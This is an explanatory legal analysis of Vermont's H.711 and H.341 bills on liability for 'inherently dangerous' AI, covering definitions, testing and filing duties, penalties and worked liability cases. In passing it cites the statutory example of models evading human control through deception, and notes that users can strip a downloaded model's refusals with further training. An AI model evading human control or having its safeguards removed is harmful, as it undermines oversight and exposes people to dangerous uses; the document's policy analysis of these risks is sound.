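# Vermont's bills on "inherently dangerous" AI systems: H.711 (2024) and H.341 (2025)

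## Where the bills came from and what "inherently dangerous" meant

H.711 and H.341 were Vermont House bills that would have made companies liable for harm from certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Rep. Monique Priestley of Bradford, who has a background in data management, was the lead sponsor of both. H.711 dates from January 2024 and H.341, a close copy, from February 2025. Neither became law. Both dealt with "inherently dangerous artificial intelligence systems". The term covered high-risk uses such as hiring, large general-purpose models with dangerous abilities, and systems that generate text, images or sound. Companies that built or ran such systems would have had to test them, report on their risks and take reasonable care to prevent harm.

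The Vermont General Assembly's page for *H.711* (2024) lists Priestley and eleven co-sponsors. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) lists eleven of the twelve as Democrats. Only three of those co-sponsors, Masland, Sibilia and White, came back for the Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025), which had nine sponsors in all. BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 25 February 2025 and its death to 29 May 2026. The sponsors also changed "oversight and liability standards" in the title to "oversight and safety standards", but H.341 still let harmed consumers sue.

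### How H.711 came about

Priestley drafted H.711 with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harmful effects of new technologies. The main public account of their work is a news report from the month the bill was filed, Pluribus News' *AI regulation frameworks emerge in Va., Vt* (2024). In it, Camille Carlton, the Center's senior policy manager, said the group had sought out Vermont lawmakers because the state had a reputation as a leader in consumer rights law.

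Vermont had also taken an early interest in AI, creating one of the country's first AI task forces in 2018. On 24 May 2022 the governor approved the Vermont General Assembly's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022), a law on how the state government itself uses and oversees AI. Legislation that year set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services, along with an advisory council. Two of H.410's four sponsors, Kevin Christie and Laura Sibilia, later sponsored H.711. H.341 would have required companies to file their safety assessments with the Division, a considerable change in the role of an office that grew out of the state's own use of AI.

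Carlton told Pluribus News that what the Center had seen with social media informed the thinking behind the bill. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, a policy paper the Center published later, blames social media products for undermining truth online and eroding children's mental health. It says AI companies, like social media companies, rush out new features and spend little on preventing the harm these may do. The Center wants legislators to settle who is liable before the damage occurs, because courts working case by case would take years to do so. This lesson is reasonable but untested, since nobody knows how social media companies would have behaved if they had faced such lawsuits from the start, and the Center offers no evidence on it.

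Priestley argued that Vermont could move quickly. "We're small enough that we are nimble," Priestley told Pluribus News, and pointed to Burlington, the state's largest city, as a technology hub. Other states might also copy a small state that moved first. Tatiana Rice, senior counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy policy group, expected the first movers on AI to be "highly influential" because legislatures want their laws to fit together. Data privacy law had already spread this way, from legislation first introduced in Washington State. H.711 never got past its first committee.

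James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, gathered a bipartisan group of legislators from around the country in autumn 2023 to work on AI rules. He shared drafts of a Connecticut bill with Priestley and with Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.710* (2024), a separate bill, largely mirrored Maldonado's Virginia bill, the Artificial Intelligence Developer Act. H.710 and H.711 are easy to confuse because both went to the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development on 9 January 2024, and Priestley led both with the same eleven co-sponsors, plus Peter Anthony on H.710. H.710 mainly addressed discrimination by high-risk and generative AI, especially where a system helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. H.711, which Priestley planned to prioritize, was a broader consumer protection bill. Its general duty to avoid harm was also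 meant to cover cases that may involve no discrimination, such as a chatbot giving a sick person dangerous advice.

### The statement of intent

Both bills open with nearly identical statements of legislative intent. Such statements impose no duties themselves. Legislators use them to tell judges what a statute is for, and judges may consult them when a later provision is unclear.

H.341's statement of intent begins by calling AI systems "products" that shift decisions and responsibility from people to software, often without direct human oversight. The word "products" matters legally because American law has well-developed rules for people injured by defective products. Courts have traditionally not applied those rules to services and have tended to think of products as physical things, so software that answers questions fits the category badly. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024)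 argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should stop asking whether a technology is tangible and ask whether it exposes society to grave, widespread harm, in which case AI would qualify as a product. Vermont's legislators could have settled by statute whether AI systems are products. H.341 does so only partly, because it calls them products in the statement of intent but defines an AI system as a "machine-based system", without using the word "product".

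The sponsors then give three reasons why a system can be inherently dangerous: its capabilities, its potential for misuse or exploitation, and its "ability to unilaterally evolve". Capability and misuse reappear later in H.341, in the passage on models that could help a novice make a weapon or find and exploit software flaws, but the bill doesn't return to unilateral evolution or define it. The nearest operative term, "substantial modification", covers new releases, retraining and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data), which are mostly things a company does to a system. "Unilaterally evolve" could mean software that keeps learning after its release, or something closer to a system that rewrites itself. A court might never have had to decide between these meanings, because no duty in the bill depends on them.

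The word "inherently" is a stretch for some of the systems the term covers. Any danger from a program that ranks job applicants comes from the decision an employer hands over to it, whereas dynamite is dangerous in itself. The definition also doesn't require proof that a particular system is dangerous, so any system in a listed category counts as inherently dangerous, even if it has never hurt anyone.

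The rest of H.341's statement of intent concerns who should be responsible for harm. AI usually reaches the public through several firms. A hospital, for example, might buy a triage tool from a software company that built it on a large AI laboratory's model. Under the statement, the original developer should be responsible for harm attributable to its system even when another firm deploys it. The sponsors also expected deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, to keep it safe and respect people's rights, but they did not intend to cover small businesses that use off-the-shelf AI within its terms of use.

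Putting responsibility on the firm at the top of the chain has a long history. Until the early twentieth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract, so a car dealer could sue the manufacturer but the driver could not. Sharkey recounts how *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that rule and let drivers and even pedestrians sue a careless carmaker. She finds a more recent parallel in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, where one firm made a bare metal turbine and another added gaskets containing asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about the asbestos, reasoning that the maker of the main product is often better placed than the maker of a part to warn about the combined danger. The analogy to AI is imperfect because a laboratory that sells a general model may have little idea what its customers'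 customers are doing with it. Sharkey's reading of the case partly addresses this problem, because the manufacturer is liable only where it had reason to know that the later activity would occur.

### Three kinds of liability

How much legal risk the "inherently dangerous" label would have created for a company depends on the kind of liability attached to it. The ordinary kind is negligence, in which a defendant is liable for harm caused by skipping a precaution that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts weigh the foreseeable risk and the gravity of the possible harm against the burden of the safeguard. A shopkeeper who leaves a puddle on the floor all afternoon is liable if a customer slips on it, but a shopkeeper who took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if a customer still slips.

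Product liability law covers injuries caused by defective products. The textbook case is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes and injures a customer because of a hairline crack in the glass. The bottler is liable however careful it was, because it is in the best position to test the bottles and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. But the crack is a manufacturing defect, an error in making one particular bottle, while complaints about an AI system are more likely to concern bad design or inadequate warnings. For those claims, Sharkey notes, most American courts have moved back towards negligence. They ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, or whether the warnings were reasonable. So a legislature that declares AI a product does not make its developers liable for every accident.

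The harshest rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay if the rubble or the tiger hurts a neighbour, however good the precautions were. An essay in the magazine Noema uses both examples and argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI the same way, because negligence law leaves a gap. A court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the developer was careful in building and releasing the system, but is unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a developer could follow the best practice of the day, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

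Both Vermont bills require developers and deployers to "exercise reasonable care" against reasonably foreseeable risks, the same standard that applies to a shop with a puddle on its floor. The bills' phrase "inherently dangerous" could suggest a stricter rule to readers who know some tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The essay uses the phrase "inherently dangerous nature" to describe activities like keeping a tiger, where the owner pays for the harm regardless of how careful they were. H.341 also lets a court presume, until the injured person proves otherwise, that a company that complied with the bill met the standard of care. That presumption would serve no purpose under the tiger rule, because the company would be liable even if it had been careful.

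Suppose a developer knows its chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice. It tests for the problem, installs filters and warns users, but the chatbot still talks a patient out of treatment they need. The developer would be liable under the dynamite rule, but under H.341 the patient would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more. In the bills, then, "inherently dangerous" determines which companies owe the duty of care but doesn't affect how strict that duty is.

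### The Center's own framework

The Center for Humane Technology's framework uses nearly the same phrase, "inherently dangerous AI", and whole passages match H.341. The definitions of developer and deployer and the list of high-risk uses are almost word for word the same. Both texts call for testing "at least as stringent" as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These similarities suggest that Priestley may have introduced a model policy the Center had already written.

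The dates make that unlikely for H.711. The framework is undated, but the Center for Humane Technology's *Areas of Work* places its release in 2024. An episode of the group's podcast, *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too* (2024), still presented it as new on 13 September, eight months after H.711 went to committee. The framework also relies on a presidential executive order of 30 October 2023, so its text in that form can be at most ten weeks older than the bill. The Center may have had a private draft while it worked with Priestley, and the overlap in wording suggests that the two documents grew out of the same work, but the public record does not show which was written first. The framework was public by the time of H.341, but that bill's obvious source is H.711. *Policy in Action*, the Center's account of the framework and its influence, mentions a US Senate hearing but not Vermont.

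The framework is a proposal for Congress. The federal Department of Commerce would enforce its paperwork requirements, which include an "AI Data Sheet" modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. The framework is also much closer to true product liability than the Vermont bills are. The Center proposes a statute that defines inherently dangerous AI as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. An injured person would then have to show, on the balance of the evidence, that the product was unreasonably unsafe in its design or its warnings.

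Under the Center for Humane Technology's framework, a developer is liable for a system's design if the likelihood and seriousness of the harm at the time of release outweigh the burden of designing the system differently and any usefulness lost by doing so. A claimant might argue that an inexpensive filter would have stopped a chatbot from giving out drug doses and hardly affected its other answers. Developers must also act on dangers that they should have discovered after release, by updating or recalling the product or by warning the firms that use it. H.341 relies instead on the general duty of reasonable care, tied to a list of nine kinds of harm. It contains no test for a defective design and no express duty to recall.

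The Center describes the developer's obligation as a duty of reasonable care, so this isn't strict liability either. It offers compliant companies the same presumption in their favour that H.341 does. It says this is because meritless lawsuits could hamper innovation and limited protection would quickly move companies towards common safety standards.

The two documents differ most in how broadly they define "inherently dangerous". The Center's term covers highly capable models and high-risk uses, and its framework is meant to cover "only the riskiest AI systems". The Vermont bills also include generative AI of any size, ability or use. Carlton had told Pluribus News that the aim was to push responsibility onto "the largest developers of high-risk products". But because the bills included generative AI, they would also have applied to a mid-sized company selling a program that illustrates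 birthday cards.

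## Which systems and companies were covered, and what they had to do

Both bills define an inherently dangerous AI system as any high-risk AI system, dual-use foundational model or generative AI system. High-risk status depends on what people use the system for, dual-use status on what the model can do, and generative status only on the kind of output the system produces.

### The three categories

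Under the Vermont General Assembly's text of H.341, a system is high-risk if someone uses it, or could foreseeably use it, for any of five purposes:

- as the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or the criminal justice system
- to sort people by sensitive traits such as race or religion
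- to run critical infrastructure directly
- in vehicles, medical devices or the safety system of a product
- to influence elections or voters

A system of any size is also high-risk if it collects biometric data, such as a face scan, without the person's consent. This is the 2025 version of the high-risk test, which the sponsors reworded after the 2024 bill.

Some of these uses are broad. Read literally, "in vehicles" would include a dashboard assistant that picks music. H.341 also does not define "controlling factor". Software that rejects job applicants by itself clearly qualifies. If the software only ranks them and a recruiter reads every file, the employer could argue that the recruiter is in control, though a very low ranking might still decide the outcome in practice. Labelling the product "advisory" would not be enough to exempt the software's maker, because foreseeable uses also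 count.

A dual-use foundational model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw material such as web text without human labels. It must also have at least 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten economic security or public health or safety. H.341 gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The bill introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangerous tasks could also count.

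Most of this wording comes from President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The three example dangers are almost word for word the same, but the Vermont bills differ in two ways that could have affected a case. The order set its threshold at "at least tens of billions of parameters", which is vague but presumably means 20 billion or more, while Vermont's threshold is 10 billion. The order also covered a model even if it had technical safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities, and the bills leave that sentence out. A developer could therefore have argued that its model doesn't "exhibit" any skill at weapons design, because it refuses such requests. The phrase "could be easily modified" partly answers this argument, since people who download a model can often remove its refusals with a little further training. The argument would be stronger for a model that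 outsiders can use only through the company's website.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, five weeks before H.341's introduction, so the sponsors reintroduced a federal definition that no longer had federal force. The federal government has since moved towards measuring abilities directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order of June 2026 that invites companies to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on classified tests of its cyber abilities. Testing abilities is harder than counting parameters, but it is a better guide to danger. Under Vermont's definition, a model with 9 billion parameters could not be a dual-use foundational model, whatever its abilities.

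A generative AI system is one that can produce synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. This definition also closely follows Biden's order. It has no test of size, use or ability. In 2025 the sponsors added AI agents, which are systems that can perform tasks autonomously for a user or another AI system. H.341 counts every agent as generative, even if it produces no content.

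### Four cases

A frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day) that a large laboratory offers to the public as a chatbot would be covered as a generative system because it writes text. It may well be a dual-use foundational model too. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so H.341's example of automated hacking is plausible.

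An image generator that makes wallpaper patterns might have one billion parameters, a tenth of the dual-use minimum, and no dangerous abilities. It is still in the same legal class as the frontier model because it produces images. A hiring filter that discards weak applications may be even smaller and generate nothing, but it is high-risk because it controls access to employment.

An ordinary spam filter should fall outside all three categories, and it did under H.711. H.341 made this less certain by adding agents, because a spam filter performs a task on a user's behalf without asking first. The literal words support treating a spam filter as an agent, but a court would probably resist that reading because the sponsors put agents inside a definition about synthetic content.

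H.341 would also have covered AI systems outside the three categories. Developers could not have distributed any system that created foreseeable risks of the harms the bill lists unless they reduced those risks "to the extent possible", considered alternatives and told deployers about the system's weaknesses. Financial injury is one of those harms, so the rule would have applied to the spam filter if its maker could foresee that it would sometimes discard a bank's fraud warning. A company deploying the filter would then also have needed a risk management programme.

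Since every chatbot is generative, the 10-billion-parameter threshold would have made almost no difference to chatbots. A developer that shrank its model from 11 billion parameters to 9 billion would have owed the same duties. The threshold could matter only for a large, dangerous general model that produces no content and is not an agent, and it is hard to think of one. The dual-use category also carries no extra duties. Only high-risk systems do, so an employer would have sent the state more reports about its hiring filter than a developer would about a chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen, unless some foreseeable use made the chatbot high-risk too.

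One reason to cover small generative systems is that a size threshold would miss harmful ones, such as a modest voice-cloning program used to trick someone into sending money to a fake grandchild. But the sponsors could have named such uses in the high-risk list without also covering programs that generate wallpaper patterns.

### Which companies

H.341 would have applied to companies that do business or advertise in Vermont, companies whose products Vermonters use, and anyone who develops, distributes or deploys high-risk AI in the state. It would have covered a California laboratory with no office in Vermont if Vermonters used its chatbot.

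The main exception is for small businesses. H.711 only stated the intention to leave out small users of off-the-shelf AI. H.341 adds an operative clause that exempts any business the US Small Business Administration (SBA) defines as small. The clause is much broader than the stated intention because it also exempts small companies that build AI.

The SBA's limits vary by industry and have 102 levels, 73 of which are based on average annual receipts. Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026) gives the current limit as $47 million for software publishers and 1,000 employees for research and development firms in engineering and the physical and life sciences. H.341 doesn't say which limit an AI company should use. A start-up with 300 employees and $60 million in annual receipts would be too big to count as a small software publisher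 but small enough to count as a small research firm. A younger start-up with 40 employees, hardly any revenue and a model that could help a novice build a weapon would be exempt under either limit.

Because H.341 used the SBA's definition of a small business, a federal change to that definition could also have changed which companies the law covered. On 20 August 2026, after H.341 had died, the SBA proposed new size limits. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that most industries would move to limits based on employment. The limit for software publishers would become 3,600 employees, and the limit for research firms would rise from 1,000 employees to 2,800. Faegre Drinker's *SBA Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards* reports that custom programming firms would keep a monetary limit, which would rise from $34 million to $531 million. Under the proposal, a software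 publisher with 3,000 employees and billions of dollars in revenue would be a small business, and H.341 would have exempted it unless a court read the bill as freezing the SBA's definition on the date of enactment.

### What developers and deployers had to do

H.341 forbids developers to sell, lease, give away or otherwise distribute an inherently dangerous system until they have carried out documented "testing, evaluation, verification, and validation". The testing must be at least as stringent as the latest version of the NIST framework. Because the rule covers giving a system away, it also applies to companies that publish models for anyone to download for free.

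NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most of the testing comes under "measure". The developer of a hiring filter, for example, would document its test data and tools, and show that the filter works in conditions like those in which employers will use it. The developer would also evaluate security, privacy, fairness and the environmental impact of training the model, and check that the filter fails safely, such as by passing an unusual application to a person.

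The developer must then tell current and potential deployers about foreseeable risks, including those from unintended or unauthorised uses, and about ways to reduce them. If the hiring filter gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, which could disadvantage applicants with disabilities, the developer should tell the employer before the sale.

Before using the filter, the employer must have a risk management policy and programme that set out the principles, processes and staff it will rely on to find, reduce and document foreseeable risks. The programme must be at least as stringent as the NIST framework and reasonable given the employer's size and complexity, the system's scope and the data the system processes.

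The employer must also file a safety and impact assessment with Vermont's Division of Artificial Intelligence before deployment and every two years afterwards, and update it after any material change in the system's purpose or type of data. H.711 listed 12 items for the assessment and H.341 lists 13. They include the system's purpose and benefits, the data behind it, its effect on consequential decisions, foreseeable misuse and monitoring after deployment. The employer must also state whether the training data has been cleared of personal information, copyrighted material and "do not train data", which owners have asked AI companies not to use. An employer that bought its filter may not know this, so it must also state whether the developer passed on the information it needs, including test results and known vulnerabilities.

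None of the 13 items mentions the dangers that define a dual-use foundational model (weapons, hacking and evading human control), although the item on foreseeable misuse could cover them. The Division would "collect and review" assessments, but H.341 gives it no power to reject one or delay a launch.

Deployers of high-risk systems must also submit test results one, six and 12 months after deployment. These reports show how reliable the system's output is, how much it has varied and what the deployer is doing about the variation. They are the only filings that must contain actual test results.

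If the Division receives notice that a deployer has not complied, it must immediately write to the deployer and order it to submit the assessment. The deployer has 45 days from receiving the letter to file. If it doesn't, the Division reports the deployer to the Attorney General.

All the filing duties fall on deployers. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot is a deployer, but one that only publishes a model for others to run would not have to file. "Deployer" also includes a business that uses AI internally, so a large insurer whose staff draft emails with a chatbot would have to file an assessment with Vermont.

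### A voluntary guide as a legal minimum

The NIST framework sets no thresholds that a system must meet. NIST says the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations choose which parts to apply. NIST expects them to show that a system is safe before deployment, but it counts a system as safe if the remaining risk is within the organisation's own risk tolerance. *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

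Suppose two companies test the same hiring filter and find that it rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. One company decides the gap is too large and retrains the filter. The other records the gap, decides it is acceptable and releases the filter. Discrimination law might stop the second company, but both have arguably followed the framework. Under a duty to test "at least as stringently" as the framework, neither company can clearly tell whether it has complied, which matters because compliance would help it defend itself in court.

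Federal officials could also have changed the testing standard without a vote in Vermont. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0, released in January 2023, as under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. H.341 lists discrimination among the harms that companies must guard against, so such changes could have weakened the standard on one of the bill's own concerns. The framework's name may change too. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old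 name.

A defender of the bills could reply that the framework leaves risk tolerance open so that other rules, including laws, can set it. NIST tells organisations to follow existing regulations on tolerance and to define a reasonable level where no guideline exists. H.341 would have supplied a legal rule by requiring reasonable care against its listed harms. NIST is also less permissive about catastrophic risks, and says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. Any fixed list of tests from January 2024 would also have become badly outdated.

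This reply works well for a judge reviewing an accident with the help of company records and expert witnesses, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding whether a model is ready for release. NIST has been adding detail through "profiles", which apply the framework to particular settings. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. H.341 doesn't specify whether the "latest version" of the framework includes them. A state agency could have settled such questions by regulation, but H.341 doesn't expressly give any office the power to write rules, even though it refers to "rules adopted under this subchapter".

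### An office with one position

The Division was poorly equipped for the work. Vermont Statutes Online's *Division of Artificial Intelligence* shows that, even after the 2026 session, its job is limited to the AI that state government develops, uses or buys. According to the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025), which came out about six weeks before H.341, the Division began with a single position, and its parent agency had other employees spend part of their time on its work. The Council recommended that the Division become a hub for advice on AI outside government, but expected even that role to require more staff with different skills. The Council had not yet recommended which part of state government should regulate AI.

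H.341 would have required companies across the economy to send assessments to the Division from 1 July 2025, about four months after the bill was introduced. Neither bill gave the Division money or staff. If 500 companies had each filed one assessment every two years, a single employee reading them all would have had to finish about one every working day, not counting updates or high-risk test results.

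Assessments may have some value even if nobody at the Division reads them. A company that has to write down the foreseeable misuses of its product may notice one it had missed, and investigators could use the record after an accident. The legislature could also have added money later if either bill had moved forward. But the test results due in the first year are useful only if someone reads them promptly. If a hiring filter's error rate doubled by the sixth month, the filter could go on turning away good applicants while the report went unread.

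## How liability would have worked

### Reasonable care and the release ban

Developers and deployers of inherently dangerous systems would have had to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks of nine kinds of harm. The Vermont General Assembly's text of H.341 lists them:

- a crime or other unlawful act
- unfair or deceptive treatment of a person, or an unlawful effect on them
- physical, financial, relational or reputational injury
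- psychological injury that would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person"
- intrusion on someone's privacy
- violation of intellectual property rights
- discrimination
- distortion of a person's behaviour that harms them or someone else physically or psychologically
- exploitation of a group's age or disability to distort behaviour with the same result

This duty would have changed little for physical injuries, because ordinary negligence law already covers them. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. H.341 would have given them one, which is probably the biggest change the list would have made.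 The item on psychological injury is badly worded, because "offensive" normally describes conduct rather than an injury, and it is unclear what would make a teenager's depression after months with a chatbot "offensive".

The release ban is stricter than reasonable care because it requires developers to reduce foreseeable risks of these harms "to the extent possible". Reasonable care takes a safeguard's burdens into account, but the ban does not mention them. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would never recommend a wrong dose. Read literally, the ban would require those refusals because they are possible, even though many people would lose useful answers.

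A court would probably have read "possible" as something closer to "practicable". But the difference could have mattered, because the bill would have let residents sue over any violation. An injured person might have argued only that the developer could have done more, without addressing what a careful developer would have done.

### Penalties and lawsuits

Any violation would have counted as an unfair practice under Vermont's consumer protection law. The section on the state's remedies, the Vermont General Assembly's *Restraining prohibited acts*, allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each unfair act, restitution to consumers and repayment of the state's costs. H.341 has no rule for counting the acts. If a court treated a developer's failure to run safety tests as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10,000, a very small amount for a large laboratory. If the court counted a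 separate violation for each of 5,000 Vermonters who used the untested chatbot, the maximum would be $50 million.

The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Civil penalty*, a company that violates an injunction owes up to $10,000 for each violation. In an extreme case, the court could have dissolved a Vermont corporation or revoked the certificate of authority that lets an out-of-state company, such as a Californian laboratory, do business in Vermont. The Attorney General already has these powers against other unfair practices.

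H.341 added some tools that H.711 lacked. With reasonable cause to suspect a violation, the Attorney General could issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over information. The company could withhold trade secrets if it disclosed that it was doing so. Laboratories may regard their test methods and training data as trade secrets, so this exception could have removed much of what an investigator needed. Fear of leaks is a weak justification for the exception, because the bill would already have exempted the material from public records requests. The Attorney General would also have run a web page explaining companies' duties and accepting complaints.

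Any Vermont resident harmed by a violation could sue for damages, an injunction, costs and attorney's fees, plus punitive damages if the violation was intentional. Recovering attorney's fees matters because Americans usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, which makes small claims too expensive to bring.

Vermont's consumer protection law already lets consumers recover fees and up to three times what they paid, but the second amount is zero for a free chatbot. The Vermont General Assembly's *Definitions* also limits "consumer" to people and businesses that agree to pay for goods or services, so someone who uses a free chatbot might not qualify. H.341 covers all individual residents, whether or not they pay, but does not cover businesses.

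### The two defences

Under H.341, courts would presume that a company met the standard of care if it complied with the bill's provisions. But the standard of care is one of those provisions, so the bill, read literally, would require a company to prove that it took reasonable care before a court would presume that it had.

A court could give the clause effect by reading "provisions" to mean only the concrete duties, such as testing, disclosure and filing. It would also have to exclude the release ban, because a developer that had reduced every risk as far as possible would hardly need a presumption of reasonable care.

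Even then the presumption would have little effect. Under the Vermont Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side to produce evidence against it, but does not shift the burden of persuading the jury. In a negligence case the injured person already has to produce evidence and persuade the jury. Someone whose expert witness can point to an obvious missing test would overcome the presumption, and someone with no evidence of carelessness would lose even if there were no presumption.

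The other defence is much stronger. A deployer that is not also the developer "shall not be found in violation" if it follows the developer's instructions and information. This clause covers every duty in the bill, so taken literally it would excuse an insurer that followed the instructions but never filed its safety assessment with the state. The sponsors presumably meant to protect deployers only from blame for harm they could not have prevented.

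### A chatbot gives bad medical advice

Suppose a telehealth company builds a chatbot on a large AI lab's model. A Vermonter who takes a blood thinner asks it about painkillers. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen without mentioning that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and the patient is hospitalized.

The patient could sue the laboratory under either bill. Bad drug advice is a foreseeable risk and bleeding is a physical injury, so the dispute would be about care and causation. If the laboratory never tested the model on drug interactions, the patient would still have to show that testing would have revealed the problem and led the laboratory to fix it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this a serious obstacle, because AI models are so opaque that an injured person may be unable to connect a missing test to a particular bad answer.

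Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, a rule H.341 does not include. The ibuprofen answer might count as a clear malfunction because it contradicts standard drug warnings, but a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not.

The telehealth company would argue that it followed the laboratory's instructions, but this defence fails if the laboratory had warned against using the model for advice on medicines. It may fail even without such a warning, because H.341 counts anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. A company that builds its own chatbot on someone else's model has arguably designed an AI system, and if it fine-tuned the model, it has probably substantially modified an AI system.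 The defence would then protect mainly businesses that use a finished product as they bought it.

If the telehealth company is small, H.341 would exempt it, while H.711 had no operative exemption. H.341 also states that complying with the bill does not excuse a company from claims under existing law, so the patient could still sue either firm for ordinary negligence, small or not. H.711 lacked this clause, so companies might have argued that the new statute replaced those claims.

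### The same case under H.792

In 2026 Priestley and 17 co-sponsors introduced *H.792*, which drops the assessments that deployers would have filed with the state and treats generative and "high-impact" AI systems as products. The high-impact category resembles the old high-risk list, but it replaces influencing elections with "synthetic relationships", in which a system mimics human interaction and emotional responses. It also includes systems that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, regardless of how many parameters they have.

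The bleeding patient could win against the laboratory in three ways, all of which still require a failure to take reasonable care.

To establish defective design, the patient must prove that the laboratory knew or should have known of the danger, and that a feasible alternative design would have reduced it without significantly impairing the product's usefulness to legitimate users. A design that checks each answer against a database of drug interactions might qualify. H.792 defines design broadly enough to include training, testing, the manner of release and unexpected behaviour, so a laboratory could not avoid liability just by claiming that it did not expect the bad advice.

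One line of this test seems to be a drafting mistake. It requires the patient to prove that the developer "accounted for" intended and foreseeable unintended uses, which is what a careful developer would want to prove. The sponsors presumably meant "failed to account for", and a court might correct the error.

**Failure to warn.** The patient could argue that a general notice about mistakes was inadequate for questions about medicines. The laboratory could answer that developers owe no warning about open and obvious dangers, and that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. H.792 presumes that a danger is not obvious to users under 18.

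If the laboratory had advertised the model as safe for checking drug combinations, a patient who reasonably relied on that claim could sue for breach of express warranty.

The laboratory would get a presumption that its product was not defective if it had tested the model in line with industry best practices, reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", considered alternatives and disclosed the risks to deployers and consumers. It must also keep a data sheet on the model's uses, training data, known risks and red-teaming results (findings from deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and include that information in the product's terms. Products that children are likely to use need assessments of their effects on cognitive and emotional development, age limits or content restrictions where risks are foreseeable, and clear disclosures. This presumption is less circular than H.341's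 because a company can document most of the conditions, though the phrase "to the extent possible" remains.

The telehealth company would be liable as a developer only if it had materially and substantially changed the model, or intentionally misused it contrary to the laboratory's warranty. If it had a risk management policy, it would get its own presumption. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users are not deployers, so a large company with 9,000 users would be exempt. The exemption does not apply to developers, so it leaves no gap in H.341 for small firms that build dangerous models.

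A court could also reduce the patient's award if the patient had been careless. If the losses were $200,000 and the patient was 25% at fault for ignoring a pharmacist's label, the companies would owe $150,000. H.792 contains no provision of its own for attorney's fees or punitive damages. The Attorney General could make rules and sue, but much enforcement would depend on injured people who could afford experts to draw up a safer chatbot design.

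The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a stricter version of the same idea. This model bill, from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If they could not produce these records, a court may assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. Following regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat liability. The patient would benefit most from the rule on records, because the developer usually holds the best evidence of poor testing.

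### A cyberattack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a Vermont hospital's network and shuts the network down. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances go to other hospitals and several patients die. This risk falls well within H.341's scope, since the bill lists crime among its nine harms and automated hacking among its dangerous capabilities.

Injured patients who live in Vermont could sue the laboratory, but patients from New Hampshire and the hospital could not, because only individual Vermont residents count as consumers. H.341 does not mention the families of patients who die. The hospital does count as a consumer under the older consumer protection law, but it would have to persuade a court that this law protects a victim that bought nothing from the laboratory. Otherwise, it could sue only for ordinary negligence. H.792 does not restrict who can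 sue, though its definition of harm covers "personal" financial injury, which may not include a hospital's lost revenue.

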